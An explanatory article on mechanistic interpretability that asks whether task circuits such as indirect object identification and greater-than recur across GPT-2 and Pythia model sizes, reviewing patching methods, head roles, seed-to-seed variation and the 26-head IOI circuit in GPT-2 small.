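# Do the same task circuits recur across model sizes in GPT-2 and Pythia?

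## Circuits, attention heads and the two model families

In research on language models, a circuit is the small part of a neural network that carries out one task, such as completing a sentence with the right one of two names. Researchers study circuits in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their answers. Some of the best-known circuits come from GPT-2 small, the smallest of four models that OpenAI released in 2019. A description of one small model is of limited use, so several groups have since looked for the same circuits in the larger GPT-2 models and in Pythia, a family of models in eight sizes that the research group EleutherAI published in 2023. Both families are much smaller and older than current commercial systems, but they remain useful because anyone can download them, run them cheaply and change their internal values during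 a computation.

### Inside a transformer

GPT-2 and Pythia are transformers that, given a text, assign a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a piece of a number. GPT-2's vocabulary holds 50,257 tokens, according to Hugging Face, whose software library includes the model. "Mary" is one token, while the year 1732 is two, "17" and "32".

The model first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small. Each position in the text has its own residual stream, a running sum that starts with this vector. The model then applies its layers in order. Each layer contains several attention heads and one MLP (a feed-forward block), each of which computes an output from the residual stream and adds it back. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by the unembedding matrix to get one score,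 called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A fixed formula converts the logits into probabilities.

An MLP works on one position at a time. Only attention heads move information between positions, and a head does this in two stages. First, it computes a query vector from the current position and a key vector from each position up to and including the current one. The match between the query and the keys sets the attention weights, which add up to one. Then the head computes a value vector from each of those positions and adds the weighted mix to the running sum at the current position. Researchers can therefore examine where a head reads separately from what it writes. They usually label heads by layer and head number, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

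Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, point out that GPT-2 small computes its logits from a running sum of the token embedding and the outputs of 144 heads and 12 MLPs, so a search over those 156 components cannot miss a direct contributor. A normalisation step rescales the sum just before the logits, so the contributions are not perfectly independent.

### The two tasks

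Most of the evidence on circuits across sizes comes from two tasks. The first is indirect object identification, or IOI. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced it for circuit research. A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should be completed with "Mary". A person could solve it by listing the names, dropping the one that occurs twice and giving the other. The metric is the logit difference, which is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". GPT-2 small averages 3.56 over 100,000 such prompts and gives the right name the higher score 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

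Circuit methods also need an altered prompt, a near copy that removes or reverses the information on which the answer depends. For IOI the papers do not agree on one:

- Wang and colleagues use three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to".
- Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, change only the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves John and Mary about equally likely.
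- Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, the main study of circuits in Pythia, change the second "John" to "Mary", so that "John" becomes the right answer.

The choice of altered prompt affects how much the logit difference drops. A third name brings the difference to roughly zero, while a swapped name makes it negative, so the same intervention can produce a drop about twice as large under the swap. Raw drops from two papers are comparable only if both used the same kind of altered prompt.

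The second task is greater-than. The prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and any two-digit completion above 32 is correct. Because a single logit difference can't cover so many correct answers, the metric is the probability difference, which is the total probability of 33 to 99 minus the total probability of 00 to 32. It ranges from −1 to 1, and Hanna and colleagues measured an average of 0.817 in GPT-2 small over 10,000 prompts. Their altered prompt changes the start year to 1701. A component that normally raises the probability of every year after 32 will then raise the probability of every year after 01, including the wrong ones, so the metric falls.

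### Circuits and faithfulness

Researchers define a circuit by treating the model as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads and MLPs. Edges run from each node to every later node that can read its output. In GPT-2, all later nodes can, because the running sum carries every output forward. A circuit is a subgraph that connects the input to the logits, and by convention it should be the smallest one that is faithful to the model's behaviour on the task.

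Hanna and colleagues test faithfulness by running the model on the original prompt while every edge outside the circuit carries the value that it had on the altered prompt. If the circuit contains what the task needs, the model should still answer correctly even though most of its internal traffic now points elsewhere. They score the result as

`faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)`

where m is the metric with only the circuit intact, b is the full model's metric on the original prompts and b′ its metric on the altered ones. Take invented numbers: a model that scores 3.5 on IOI prompts and −3.5 on swapped ones, and a circuit that scores 2.1. Its faithfulness is 5.6 / 7, or 80%. Someone who simply divided 2.1 by 3.5 would report 60%.

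There is no standard threshold for how much of a model's performance a circuit must recover. Hanna and colleagues aimed for at least 85% with 1 to 2% of the edges. Tigges and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that reached 80%. The 26-head IOI circuit in GPT-2 small recovers 87% by Wang and colleagues' somewhat different measure. They disabled heads at particular positions and left all the MLPs running.

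A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. If a model has two identical routes to the answer and either one is enough, a circuit that includes only one will still pass the faithfulness test. Wang and colleagues added a completeness test, which removes the same components from the circuit and the full model, for many choices of components, and checks that the two still behave alike. The number of possible choices grows exponentially with the size of the circuit, and their own circuit failed on the hardest ones they found. Tigges and colleagues call the test complex and resource-intensive and rely on faithfulness, so we can be less sure that a published Pythia circuit contains everything the model uses.

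### Ablation and path patching on the IOI prompt

Ablation is the simplest intervention. To find out whether head 9.6 matters on the John-and-Mary prompt, researchers run the prompt with the head's output replaced by something uninformative and measure the new logit difference. A large drop means the head was useful.

Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with its average over many prompts rather than with zero, because later components may depend on the head's usual average output, and they found that zeros gave noisy results. They took the average over the three-name prompts because every real IOI prompt contains a repeated name, and an average over those would preserve the information that a name repeats, which the task depends on. They also averaged within one sentence template at a time to keep the grammar constant. The averaged output can still indicate that there is a name at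 some position, but not which name it is or that one occurs twice.

Ablating a head disturbs everything downstream of it at once, whereas path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, isolates one connection. For example, it can test whether head 8.6 influences where head 9.6 attends.

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the three-name prompt, and record the output of every head in both runs.
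2. Start a third run on the original prompt. Hold every head at its recorded original output, except 8.6, which gets its output from the three-name prompt. Let the MLPs recompute.
3. In that run, work out the query that 9.6 would now form, and save it. With all other heads held fixed, any change in the query came from 8.6 directly or through MLPs, and not by way of another head.
4. Run the original prompt once more with everything free to respond normally, except that 9.6 receives the saved query.
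5. Compare the logit difference with that of the untouched model, and average over many prompt pairs (Wang and colleagues used more than 200).

If the logit difference drops, the connection from 8.6 to the query of 9.6 carries information used in the task. A full analysis starts with the logits as the receiver, finds the heads that affect them, makes those heads the new receivers, and repeats the process back towards the input. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, followed the same procedure on GPT-2 medium.

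Papers also differ in how they treat MLPs. Both IOI studies let the MLPs recompute during patching, so their circuits list only attention heads. Hanna and colleagues patched MLPs as separate components, and the greater-than circuit includes several. Two published circuits can therefore differ in their number of parts because the studies counted different kinds of components.

### Estimating every connection at once

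Path patching needs separate runs for each connection, or edge. Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, treating the query, key and value inputs of each head as separate destinations. By the same method, GPT-2 XL, the largest of the four GPT-2 models, has about 2.2 million edges, and each run also takes longer.

Edge attribution patching (EAP), which the researcher Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates the effect of patching without doing it. It depends on gradients. For each number inside the network, the gradient is the rate at which a chosen loss changes when that number moves slightly, and one backward pass through the network supplies the gradients for all of them. With the loss set to minus the task metric, the score of an edge is

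`score = (a′ − a) · g`

where a is the sending component's output on the original prompt, a′ its output on the altered prompt, and g the gradient of the loss at the receiving component's input. In words, the score is how far the signal would move, multiplied by how steeply the loss responds. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough for all 32,491 edges.

The estimate is inaccurate when the gradient at the original prompt poorly predicts the effect of a larger change. The loss may have a near-zero gradient with respect to a component's output even though replacing that output entirely would change the answer. In the extreme case, the loss measures how far the patched model's predictions have moved from the unpatched model's. At the original prompt, both that distance and its gradient are zero, so every edge gets a score of zero.

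EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) repairs this by measuring the slope at several points on the way from one prompt to the other. Hanna and colleagues blend the token vectors of the altered and original prompts in m steps, take the gradient at each blend and use the average:

`score = (a′ − a) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₘ) / m`

They chose m = 5, meaning inputs that are 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% original. The method takes about five times as much compute as EAP, but the number of passes still does not depend on the number of edges. In their tests on GPT-2 small, EAP-IG found more faithful circuits than EAP on many of the six tasks, although circuits from real patching sometimes beat both.

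Patching is practical for a study of one finished model, but Tigges and colleagues wanted circuits for four tasks at 154 points in training, or 616 circuits for every model size. At GPT-2 small's edge count, patching each edge once for each circuit would take about 20 million runs, before averaging over prompts. Instead, at each checkpoint they scored the edges with EAP-IG and searched for the smallest set of high-scoring edges that passed the 80% threshold. Even so, they left the two largest Pythia models out of this step to save computation.

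The faithfulness test at the end actually intervenes on the model, which limits the harm from relying on estimates. If the gradients are misleading, the search has to add more edges before the circuit passes, or it fails to find one. EAP-IG doesn't show what the chosen heads do, so Tigges and colleagues went back to path patching, along with separate tests of individual heads, to establish that.

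### Head roles

A head's role is what it does in a circuit. The role names below recur in the work on GPT-2 and Pythia. "S" stands for the subject of the IOI sentence, the name that occurs twice.

- A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one and copies information about it forward.
- A duplicate-token head attends from a token to an earlier occurrence of the same token, and signals that the token is a repeat and where the first one was.
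- An induction head handles the pattern A B … A: at the second A it attends to B and raises the score of B as the next token. It depends on a previous-token head, which has already marked B as the token that followed A.
- An S-inhibition head attends from the end of the prompt to the second mention of the repeated name, and writes a signal that steers name mover heads away from that name.
- A name mover head attends from the end of the prompt to a name and copies it to the output.
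- A backup name mover head does little of this normally and takes over when researchers ablate the regular name movers.
- A negative name mover head attends to names and lowers their scores. Later work described a more general behaviour under the name copy suppression: the head lowers the score of a token that is already predicted and appears earlier in the text.
- A successor head raises the next item of an ordered series, such as Friday after Thursday, and contributes to the greater-than task.

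Several of these roles can be tested without the task's own prompts. For name movers, Wang and colleagues take the model's internal state at a name, apply only the part of the head that determines what it writes, and check whether the name is among the five highest-scoring tokens. For induction heads, they give the model a sequence of random tokens followed by a copy of it, and measure the head's attention to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence. Tigges and colleagues test successor heads on numbers, weekdays and months, counting how often the head favours the true successor over every other item in the set.

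None of these tests refers to a layer or head number, so the same test applies to a model with 48 heads and a model with 1,440. Researchers can therefore look for a role in a model whose head positions don't correspond to those in GPT-2 small. The scores vary by degree, however, and Tigges and colleagues concede that any cut-off for calling a head a name mover is somewhat arbitrary, so they apply the same cut-offs to every checkpoint.

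### GPT-2 and Pythia

The Pythia figures below come from *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the suite. The GPT-2 figures come from the online *Model Selection Guide*, a secondary source, but the circuit papers confirm that GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads. The second-to-last column is the number of layers times the heads per layer, and the last is the length of the model's vectors divided by the heads per layer.

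| Model | Parameters | Layers | Heads per layer | Total heads | Width of each head |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 124M | 12 | 12 | 144 | 64 |
| GPT-2 medium | 355M | 24 | 16 | 384 | 64 |
| GPT-2 large | 774M | 36 | 20 | 720 | 64 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 48 | 25 | 1,200 | 64 |
| Pythia-70M | 70M | 6 | 8 | 48 | 64 |
| Pythia-160M | 160M | 12 | 12 | 144 | 64 |
| Pythia-410M | 410M | 24 | 16 | 384 | 64 |
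| Pythia-1B | 1.0B | 16 | 8 | 128 | 256 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 384 | 128 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 80 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 128 |
| Pythia-12B | 12B | 36 | 40 | 1,440 | 128 |

In GPT-2, the number of heads rises with every step up in size, and each head has the same width. In Pythia, the number of heads does not always rise with size. Pythia-1B has 128 heads, a third of the 384 in Pythia-410M, because it has fewer layers and a few very wide heads in each. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B have the same number of heads, and so do the 2.8B and 6.9B models. Anyone counting the heads in a circuit has to allow for these differences. Pythia-160M has the same number of layers and heads and the same vector length as GPT-2 small, and Pythia-410M matches GPT-2 medium in the same ways.

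The names also overstate the size of the smallest models. Pythia-70M has only about 19 million parameters outside its embedding matrices, and Biderman and colleagues recommend using the count without embeddings to measure size. Older texts list GPT-2 small as 117M and GPT-2 medium as 345M because of an early miscount that OpenAI later corrected.

Biderman and colleagues built Pythia for comparisons of this kind. They trained all eight sizes on the same data in the same order, about 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of English text. (They trained a second set of eight on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates.) For each model they published 154 checkpoints, or saved copies: one from before training began, ten from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one from every 1,000 steps until step 143,000. A step covers about 2.1 million tokens at every size, so by step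 4,000 the 70M and 12B models have trained on the same 8.4 billion tokens. If their circuits differ at that point, the data cannot be the reason, though depth, head width and learning rate also vary with size.

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 on WebText, a set of millions of web pages. OpenAI released one finished copy of each of the four sizes, so researchers can compare the final models but cannot observe how circuits form during training.

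The two families also differ in construction. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's vector before the first layer, while Pythia encodes position inside the attention heads, using rotary embedding. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and to score possible next tokens, while Pythia uses a separate matrix for each. Pythia also uses the tokenizer from GPT-NeoX-20B, an earlier model, so the two families may split the same text differently.

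The order of computation within a layer is probably the difference between GPT-2 and Pythia that matters most for circuits. In GPT-2, the attention heads run before the MLP, so their output is part of the MLP's input. In Pythia, the heads and the MLP run in parallel on the same input, so the heads' output can only affect MLPs in later layers. The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small includes a connection from head 9.1 to the MLP in layer 9. No Pythia model can have a connection from a head to the MLP in the same layer, even if it solves the task by the same steps.

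## What counts as the same circuit in two models

Head 9.6 in GPT-2 small is a name mover. GPT-2 medium also has a head 9.6, but there is no reason to expect it to do the same job. The head number is only a label, because all heads in a layer read the same residual stream and add their outputs back to it. Swapping the weights of heads 9.6 and 9.7 would not change the model's answers. The layer number does carry information, because layers run in order, but the same number can correspond to different relative depths. Layer 9 is the tenth of 12 layers in GPT-2 small and the tenth of 24 in GPT-2 medium.

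The problem also arises between two models of the same size. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that if researchers retrain a model on the same data from different random weights, the head with a given number may not end up with the same function. Anyone who claims that two models share a circuit therefore has to say in what respect the circuits match.

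### Criteria of sameness

Two models can share a behaviour, for example if both give the right name the higher score on 99% of IOI prompts. Comparing their circuits requires shared behaviour, but it is only weak evidence that the circuits match, because different mechanisms can produce the same answers. The other criteria require examining the models' internals.

| What the models share | Trott's name for it | Example of a claim |
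| --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour | (not on the list) | Both models solve 99% of IOI prompts |
| Head roles | Functional | Both have heads that attend to a name and copy it to the output |
| Connections between roles | Relational | In both, S-inhibition heads change where name movers attend |
| Depth | Positional | In both, name movers sit about four-fifths of the way through the layers |
| Time of formation | Developmental | In both, name movers appear after about 2 billion tokens |
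| Number of heads | (not on the list) | Both need three heads to carry the answer |

Trott's names come from five "axes of correspondence", borrowed from neuroscience. No two brains match cell for cell, so neuroscientists compare cells by function, gene expression, connections and timing. The fifth axis, which the table omits, is configurational, meaning that heads with the same function might occupy the same region of the space of possible weights. In the essay *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott reports knowing of no test of this, even for induction heads, which match well on the other four axes.

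Trott treats function as the minimal standard and concedes that it is probably the only axis on which two circuits must match to count as doing the same thing. The other axes add information. For example, if two circuits have the same roles but form at different times, and the difference follows model size, researchers have learned something about size. A circuit's roles and the connections between them make up its algorithm, which is the ordered steps described without reference to particular heads.

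A circuit can meet one criterion and fail another, for instance by forming at the same point in training in two models but in different layers. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how Pythia models separate the senses of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They looked for heads that attend from "lamb" to the word that settles its meaning. They tested nine training runs of Pythia-14M, a six-layer model smaller than the eight in the original suite. In every run, attention to the word that settles the meaning rose most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head that attended most to it was in layer 3 in about half of the runs and in layer 4 in the rest (counting layers from one).

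Function is less clear-cut than the table suggests, because whether two heads seem to share one depends on how demanding the test is. Rivière and Trott altered their sentences, for instance by putting "kind of" between the disambiguating word and the noun. The candidate heads in Pythia-14M did poorly on the altered sentences, while several heads in Pythia-410M still attended to the right word. So although both models appear to have disambiguation heads when tested on the original sentences, the altered ones make those in Pythia-14M look more like heads that do something simpler that happens to help. Even if two heads do share a role, one can be far more important to its model than the other. Ablating candidate heads did about 30 times more damage in Pythia-14M, which has 24 heads, than in Pythia-410M, which has 384.

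Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to test for a shared algorithm without having to describe it. They make altered versions of each model by changing components outside its known circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact. Then they record how often two versions of the same model are closer to each other than to a version of the other model. "Closer" means that a linear transformation maps one set of internal states onto the other more accurately. If the two models share an algorithm, versions of the same model should be closer about half the time, and the two models score 1. If versions of the same model are always closer, the two models score 0.

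The score was first tested on hand-built models with known algorithms for a toy task. Models that sorted a list in different ways averaged 0.43 with one another, while sorting models averaged 0.01 with counting models, so a middling score may indicate related algorithms. On IOI, the average score was 0.73 among GPT-2 models, 0.92 among Pythia models, and 0.13 between the two families. By this criterion, Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-160M share an algorithm.

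The scores within a family are weaker evidence than they look, because models in one family share an architecture and training data, and that alone could make their internal states similar. The method would be more convincing if Sun and Toneva had also tried it on two models from one family that solve IOI in different ways. Sun and Toneva also can't explain why Pythia-160M scores unusually high with GPT-2 medium, or why Pythia-410M does with GPT-2 small.

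### Why differences between seeds matter

A difference between two model sizes is weak evidence of an effect of size unless it exceeds the usual difference between models of one size trained with different seeds. The seed is a number that fixes the random weights from which training starts. Suppose researchers find a name mover halfway through the layers of Pythia-160M and two-thirds of the way through Pythia-410M. They can't yet attribute the difference to size, because the two models also started from different random weights. A second Pythia-160M trained with a new seed might also have its name mover two-thirds of the way through.

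A match between sizes can also mislead. In Pythia-14M, the disambiguation head falls in one of two layers about equally often. Two runs will therefore agree on the layer about half the time by chance, so one matching pair is very weak evidence of a shared circuit.

### Previous-token heads in 36 Pythia models

Trott applied this comparison to previous-token heads, one of the simplest kinds of head, in Pythia-14M, 70M, 160M and 410M. The test used nine seeds of each size at 16 checkpoints, most of them within the first 1,000 training steps. Each model processed sentences from ten English stories of about 1,000 words. Trott scored every head from 0 to 1 by averaging the attention weight from each token to the one before it, then took the highest score in each model at each checkpoint.

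The score began to rise sharply at about the same time at all four sizes, between steps 512 and 2,000, or after roughly 1 to 4 billion tokens. Pythia has only three checkpoints in that range, so smaller differences in timing would be hard to detect. The score curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between two seeds of the same size and 0.95 between two models of different sizes. These correlations are high partly because any two curves that stay flat and then rise once at about the same step will correlate strongly.

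In larger models, the score began to rise slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. To compare these differences with the variation between seeds, Trott placed all 36 models on a two-dimensional map, with similar curves close together. The average distance from one size to the other sizes, divided by the spread among that size's own seeds, was 11.4 for Pythia-14M, 3.4 for 70M, 2.4 for 160M and 4.0 for 410M. A ratio of 1 would mean that sizes differ no more than seeds do. The effect of size on these curves is therefore small but larger than the effect of the seed.

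Depth was much less consistent. In Pythia-14M the strongest previous-token heads were in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. These may well be the same heads that Rivière and Trott found, because the disambiguating word in their original sentences comes directly before the noun. The two results are therefore probably not independent. Across sizes, attention to the previous token showed some sign of peaking in the middle layers and falling in later ones. Trott also tried a score that divides attention to the previous token by attention to the current one. The timing results stayed the same but the depth results changed, which is another reason to treat the depth results with caution.

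All of this concerns where heads attend. Trott did not ablate the heads, so the test doesn't show that the models use them in the same way, or at all.

### How well attention patterns match across seeds

Trott's test follows one simple pattern, whereas Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared all of a model's heads, whatever they do. They trained 13 GPT-like architectures. Twelve were small, with 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, and either with or without MLPs. The other was the full GPT-2 small architecture. They trained each architecture separately with two optimisers (the rules that update the weights), Adam and AdamW, for a total of 26 configurations. They ran each small configuration with 50 different seeds and each GPT-2 small configuration with five.

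Their measure works as follows:

1. Take one head in one model, run a fixed set of prompts and record its attention weights.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between these weights and those of every head in the same layer of a second model. Identical patterns score 1.
3. Average over the prompts and keep the score of the best match, so that head numbers don't matter.
4. Repeat with every other seed and average.

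Heads in the middle layers had the worst matches. In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, the average match score was close to 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was 40% to 80% of the way through, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. Longer prompts made the matches worse. Attention weights are never negative and can't fall on later tokens, so even unrelated heads probably score well above zero. The drop in the middle layers is therefore more informative than the 0.70 itself.

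The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit are in layers 7 and 8, about two-thirds to three-quarters of the way through the model, which is within the unstable range. Attention patterns in these layers may therefore differ between seeds, even if every model has some S-inhibition heads. Bali and colleagues did not look at tasks or roles, so they did not test this.

When they allowed matches from any layer, most heads still matched best with a head at the same depth, though some in the middle of the model matched best with heads in neighbouring layers. This supports relative depth as a rough criterion. They also found that the residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it, but they used a different similarity measure for it, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. If the finding holds, models trained from different seeds may represent similar information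 using different sets of heads, which is a reason to compare algorithms before individual heads.

Training with the AdamW optimiser, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, made heads in the deeper models clearly more stable across seeds, while the models predicted text about as well as before. The amount of variation across seeds therefore depends on the training recipe, so researchers can't measure it in one model family and assume it applies to another.

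### Circuit size in six models as large as GPT-2 small

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison between seeds to IOI. They tested GPT-2 small and five models of the same architecture from Mistral, a Stanford project on reproducible training. The five Mistral models differ from one another only in seed. All six models solve between 98.9% and 99.8% of the IOI prompts.

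The method is an interchange intervention. Take two prompts that differ only in the repeated name, so that one calls for "Mary" and the other for "John". Run the first, but at the last token replace the outputs of a chosen set of heads with their outputs on the second prompt, the donor. The intervention succeeds if the model now scores the donor's answer above its own. He and colleagues define circuit size as the number of heads in the smallest set that succeeds on more than a given share of prompt pairs:

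`M(τ) = min { |S| : μ(S) > τ }`

where S is a set of heads, μ(S) its success rate and τ the threshold. Unlike in a faithfulness test, only the chosen heads take values from the other prompt, and they have to reverse the answer by themselves.

For each model, they picked the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and tried all 16,384 subsets of them on 2,048 prompt pairs. They also tried every pair of the model's 144 heads to make sure the shortlist had not missed a smaller circuit.

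| Model | Accuracy | Best pair | Best three | Heads needed at 0.9 | Heads needed at 0.95 | Smallest set at 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 0.466 | 0.905 | 3 | 4 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 0.963 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 | 8.4, 10.10 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 0.907 | 0.992 | 2 | 3 | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 0.975 | 0.999 | 2 | 2 | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 0.905 | 0.990 | 2 | 3 | 8.6, 10.0 |
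| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 0.956 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 | 8.7, 9.0 |

At a threshold of 0.9, GPT-2 small needs three heads and every seed model needs two. At 0.95 the seed models no longer agree among themselves: three need two heads and two need three. (The figure of four for GPT-2 small at 0.95 covers only its 14 shortlisted heads.)

The agreement at 0.9 is fragile. The two-head circuits in seeds 49 and 343 and the three-head circuit in GPT-2 small all clear the threshold by less than one percentage point, and at 0.91 each would need one more head. Circuit size can also change during training without any visible change in behaviour. For seed 21, the circuit size at 0.95 goes from two heads to three and back to two over the second half of training, while accuracy stays above 98%.

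The success rates are easier to interpret than the head counts. The best pair succeeds 90.5 to 97.5% of the time in the five Mistral seed models, but only 46.6% of the time in GPT-2 small. Differences in training recipe may explain the gap. The Mistral models were trained on OpenWebText, an open recreation of OpenAI's WebText, and they divide the attention scores in each layer by an extra factor that grows with depth. Alternatively, OpenAI's run may be unusual even for its own recipe. With only one GPT-2 small run, nobody can tell which explanation is right.

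In the last column, all five seed models have one head from layer 8 and one from layer 9 or 10, which is more regular than the Pythia results on depth would suggest. The head numbers follow no pattern. Head 8.7 appears twice, but five random draws from 12 numbers contain a repeat about 62% of the time. In GPT-2 small, all three heads are S-inhibition heads from the published circuit. The layers suggest that each seed model pairs an S-inhibition head with a name mover, but that is a guess until someone tests the heads' roles.

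These circuits are small because the intervention replaces head outputs only at the last token. In IOI, the heads that detect the repeated name act at earlier tokens, where activations stay as they were in the original prompt. The intervention can therefore change only the heads that act at the end, mainly S-inhibition heads and name movers. Both names occupy the same positions in the two prompts, so S-inhibition heads with donor outputs can direct the unpatched name movers to the other name. This is probably why three S-inhibition heads are enough in GPT-2 small. These sizes are not comparable with the 26 heads of the published IOI circuit, which include the earlier steps.

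Five seeds are few, but He and colleagues found a similar spread in a larger sample of much simpler models, 30 small recurrent networks trained to track whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but at a threshold of 0.9, ten needed two hidden units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

The choice of prompts also adds noise. If researchers try many sets of heads on the same prompts and keep the best, one may clear the threshold by luck. In the language models, He and colleagues set thresholds half a percentage point above what the best set of a given size could really achieve. The usual procedure still declared a circuit of that size sufficient 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

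### Criteria that remain usable across sizes

Time of formation is the most reliable of the criteria tested across random seeds. Previous-token heads form at similar enough times across seeds of the same model size that a small effect of size is detectable. However, Trott's comparison stops at 410M parameters and can't include OpenAI's GPT-2 models, which have no public training checkpoints.

Relative depth is useful only as a broad range. One layer in a six-layer model is 17% of its depth, and seeds of Pythia-14M differ by that much. Relative depth can still support a claim that a role belongs to the later half of the network, but showing that the role moves from 60% to 70% of the way through as models grow requires several seeds at each size.

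Head counts need the most care. A difference of one head between two sizes is no larger than the difference between seeds at a threshold of 0.95. On a task that asks for the capital of a country, He and colleagues found that the Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters need three, two and three heads. With one run per size, these counts are no evidence that the number of heads rises or falls with size. A doubled or tripled count would be much harder to attribute to the seed, provided both counts used the same threshold and kind of intervention.

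Roles and the connections between them remain the natural basis for calling two circuits the same, since they don't depend on head numbers or exact layers. But there is little evidence on whether they stay the same across random seeds. Trott and Bali and colleagues measured attention without testing roles, and He and colleagues measured which heads carry the answer without tracing how they connect. If a role is present in one model and absent from a larger one, we don't know how often it would also be absent from a model of the smaller size trained with a different seed.

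Researchers could close part of this gap for GPT-2 by running the same IOI tests on all the Mistral project's models. According to Bali and colleagues, the project trained five seeds at more than one model size, so the tests would show directly whether results differ more between sizes than between seeds.

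## Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and medium

Indirect object identification provides the best evidence on whether attention head roles and their connections recur in a larger GPT-2 model. Wang and colleagues traced the task's circuit in GPT-2 small, and Merullo and colleagues traced it in GPT-2 medium by nearly the same method.

### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output, but it is easier to follow in the order in which the model runs. On the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the steps are:

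1. At the word "and", just after the first "John", previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 record that the token before was "John".
2. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend to the first "John". They write that the name is a repeat and where it first occurred. Head 0.10 does the same less cleanly, with some attention on the words in between.
3. At the same position, induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to the "and" that the previous-token heads marked. Heads 5.8 and 5.9 do so more weakly. In ordinary text, an induction head would now raise the score of "and" as the next word. Here its output serves as a second pointer to the first "John".
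4. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 attend to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and bring the pointer forward.
5. Also at "to", the pointer enters the queries of name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 and turns them away from "John". They attend to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy it to the output.
6. Negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10 attend to "Mary" as well and lower its score, though not by enough to change the answer.

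Eight backup name movers complete the circuit: 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9. That makes 26 heads. (The abstract of the conference version by Wang and colleagues gives 28, but the heads listed in the paper add up to 26.)

The signal that reaches the name movers is mostly about position. To establish this, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads with their outputs on altered sentences. When the altered sentence had different names in the same places, the logit difference fell only from 3.55 to 2.45. When it kept "John" as the repeated name but swapped the places of the first "John" and "Mary", the difference fell to −0.99, so the model now preferred the wrong name. A simple sum fits all six combinations they tried, with an average error of 7% of the original difference:

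`logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name`

Here "position" is 1 if the signal points to the original place and −1 if it points to the other name's place. "Name" is 1 for the original repeated name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the other name in the sentence. The S-inhibition heads therefore steer the name movers away from a place in the text more than away from the word "John".

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

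With everything outside the circuit ablated, the logit difference is 3.10, compared with 3.56 for the full model, which gives the 87% mentioned earlier. Wang and colleagues also tested a reduced circuit of 13 heads, without the backup heads, the negative heads and the three heads with weak attention patterns. It came within 0.1 of the full model, so a good faithfulness score doesn't establish whether the other half of the published circuit belongs there.

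The completeness test partly separates the two circuits. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole roles, the 26-head circuit stayed close to the model, while the 13-head circuit matched it much less closely. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some for which circuit and model differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. One such set contains two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Because the damaging sets mix roles in this way, it is hard to tell from them what is missing.

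To test minimality, Wang and colleagues looked for a situation in which each head matters. For example, once the other two duplicate-token heads are gone, removing head 0.1 lowers the logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60. Each of the 26 heads has some situation in which removing it changes the difference by at least 1% of the full model's. For two of the backup heads, the change is only 0.04, barely above that threshold.

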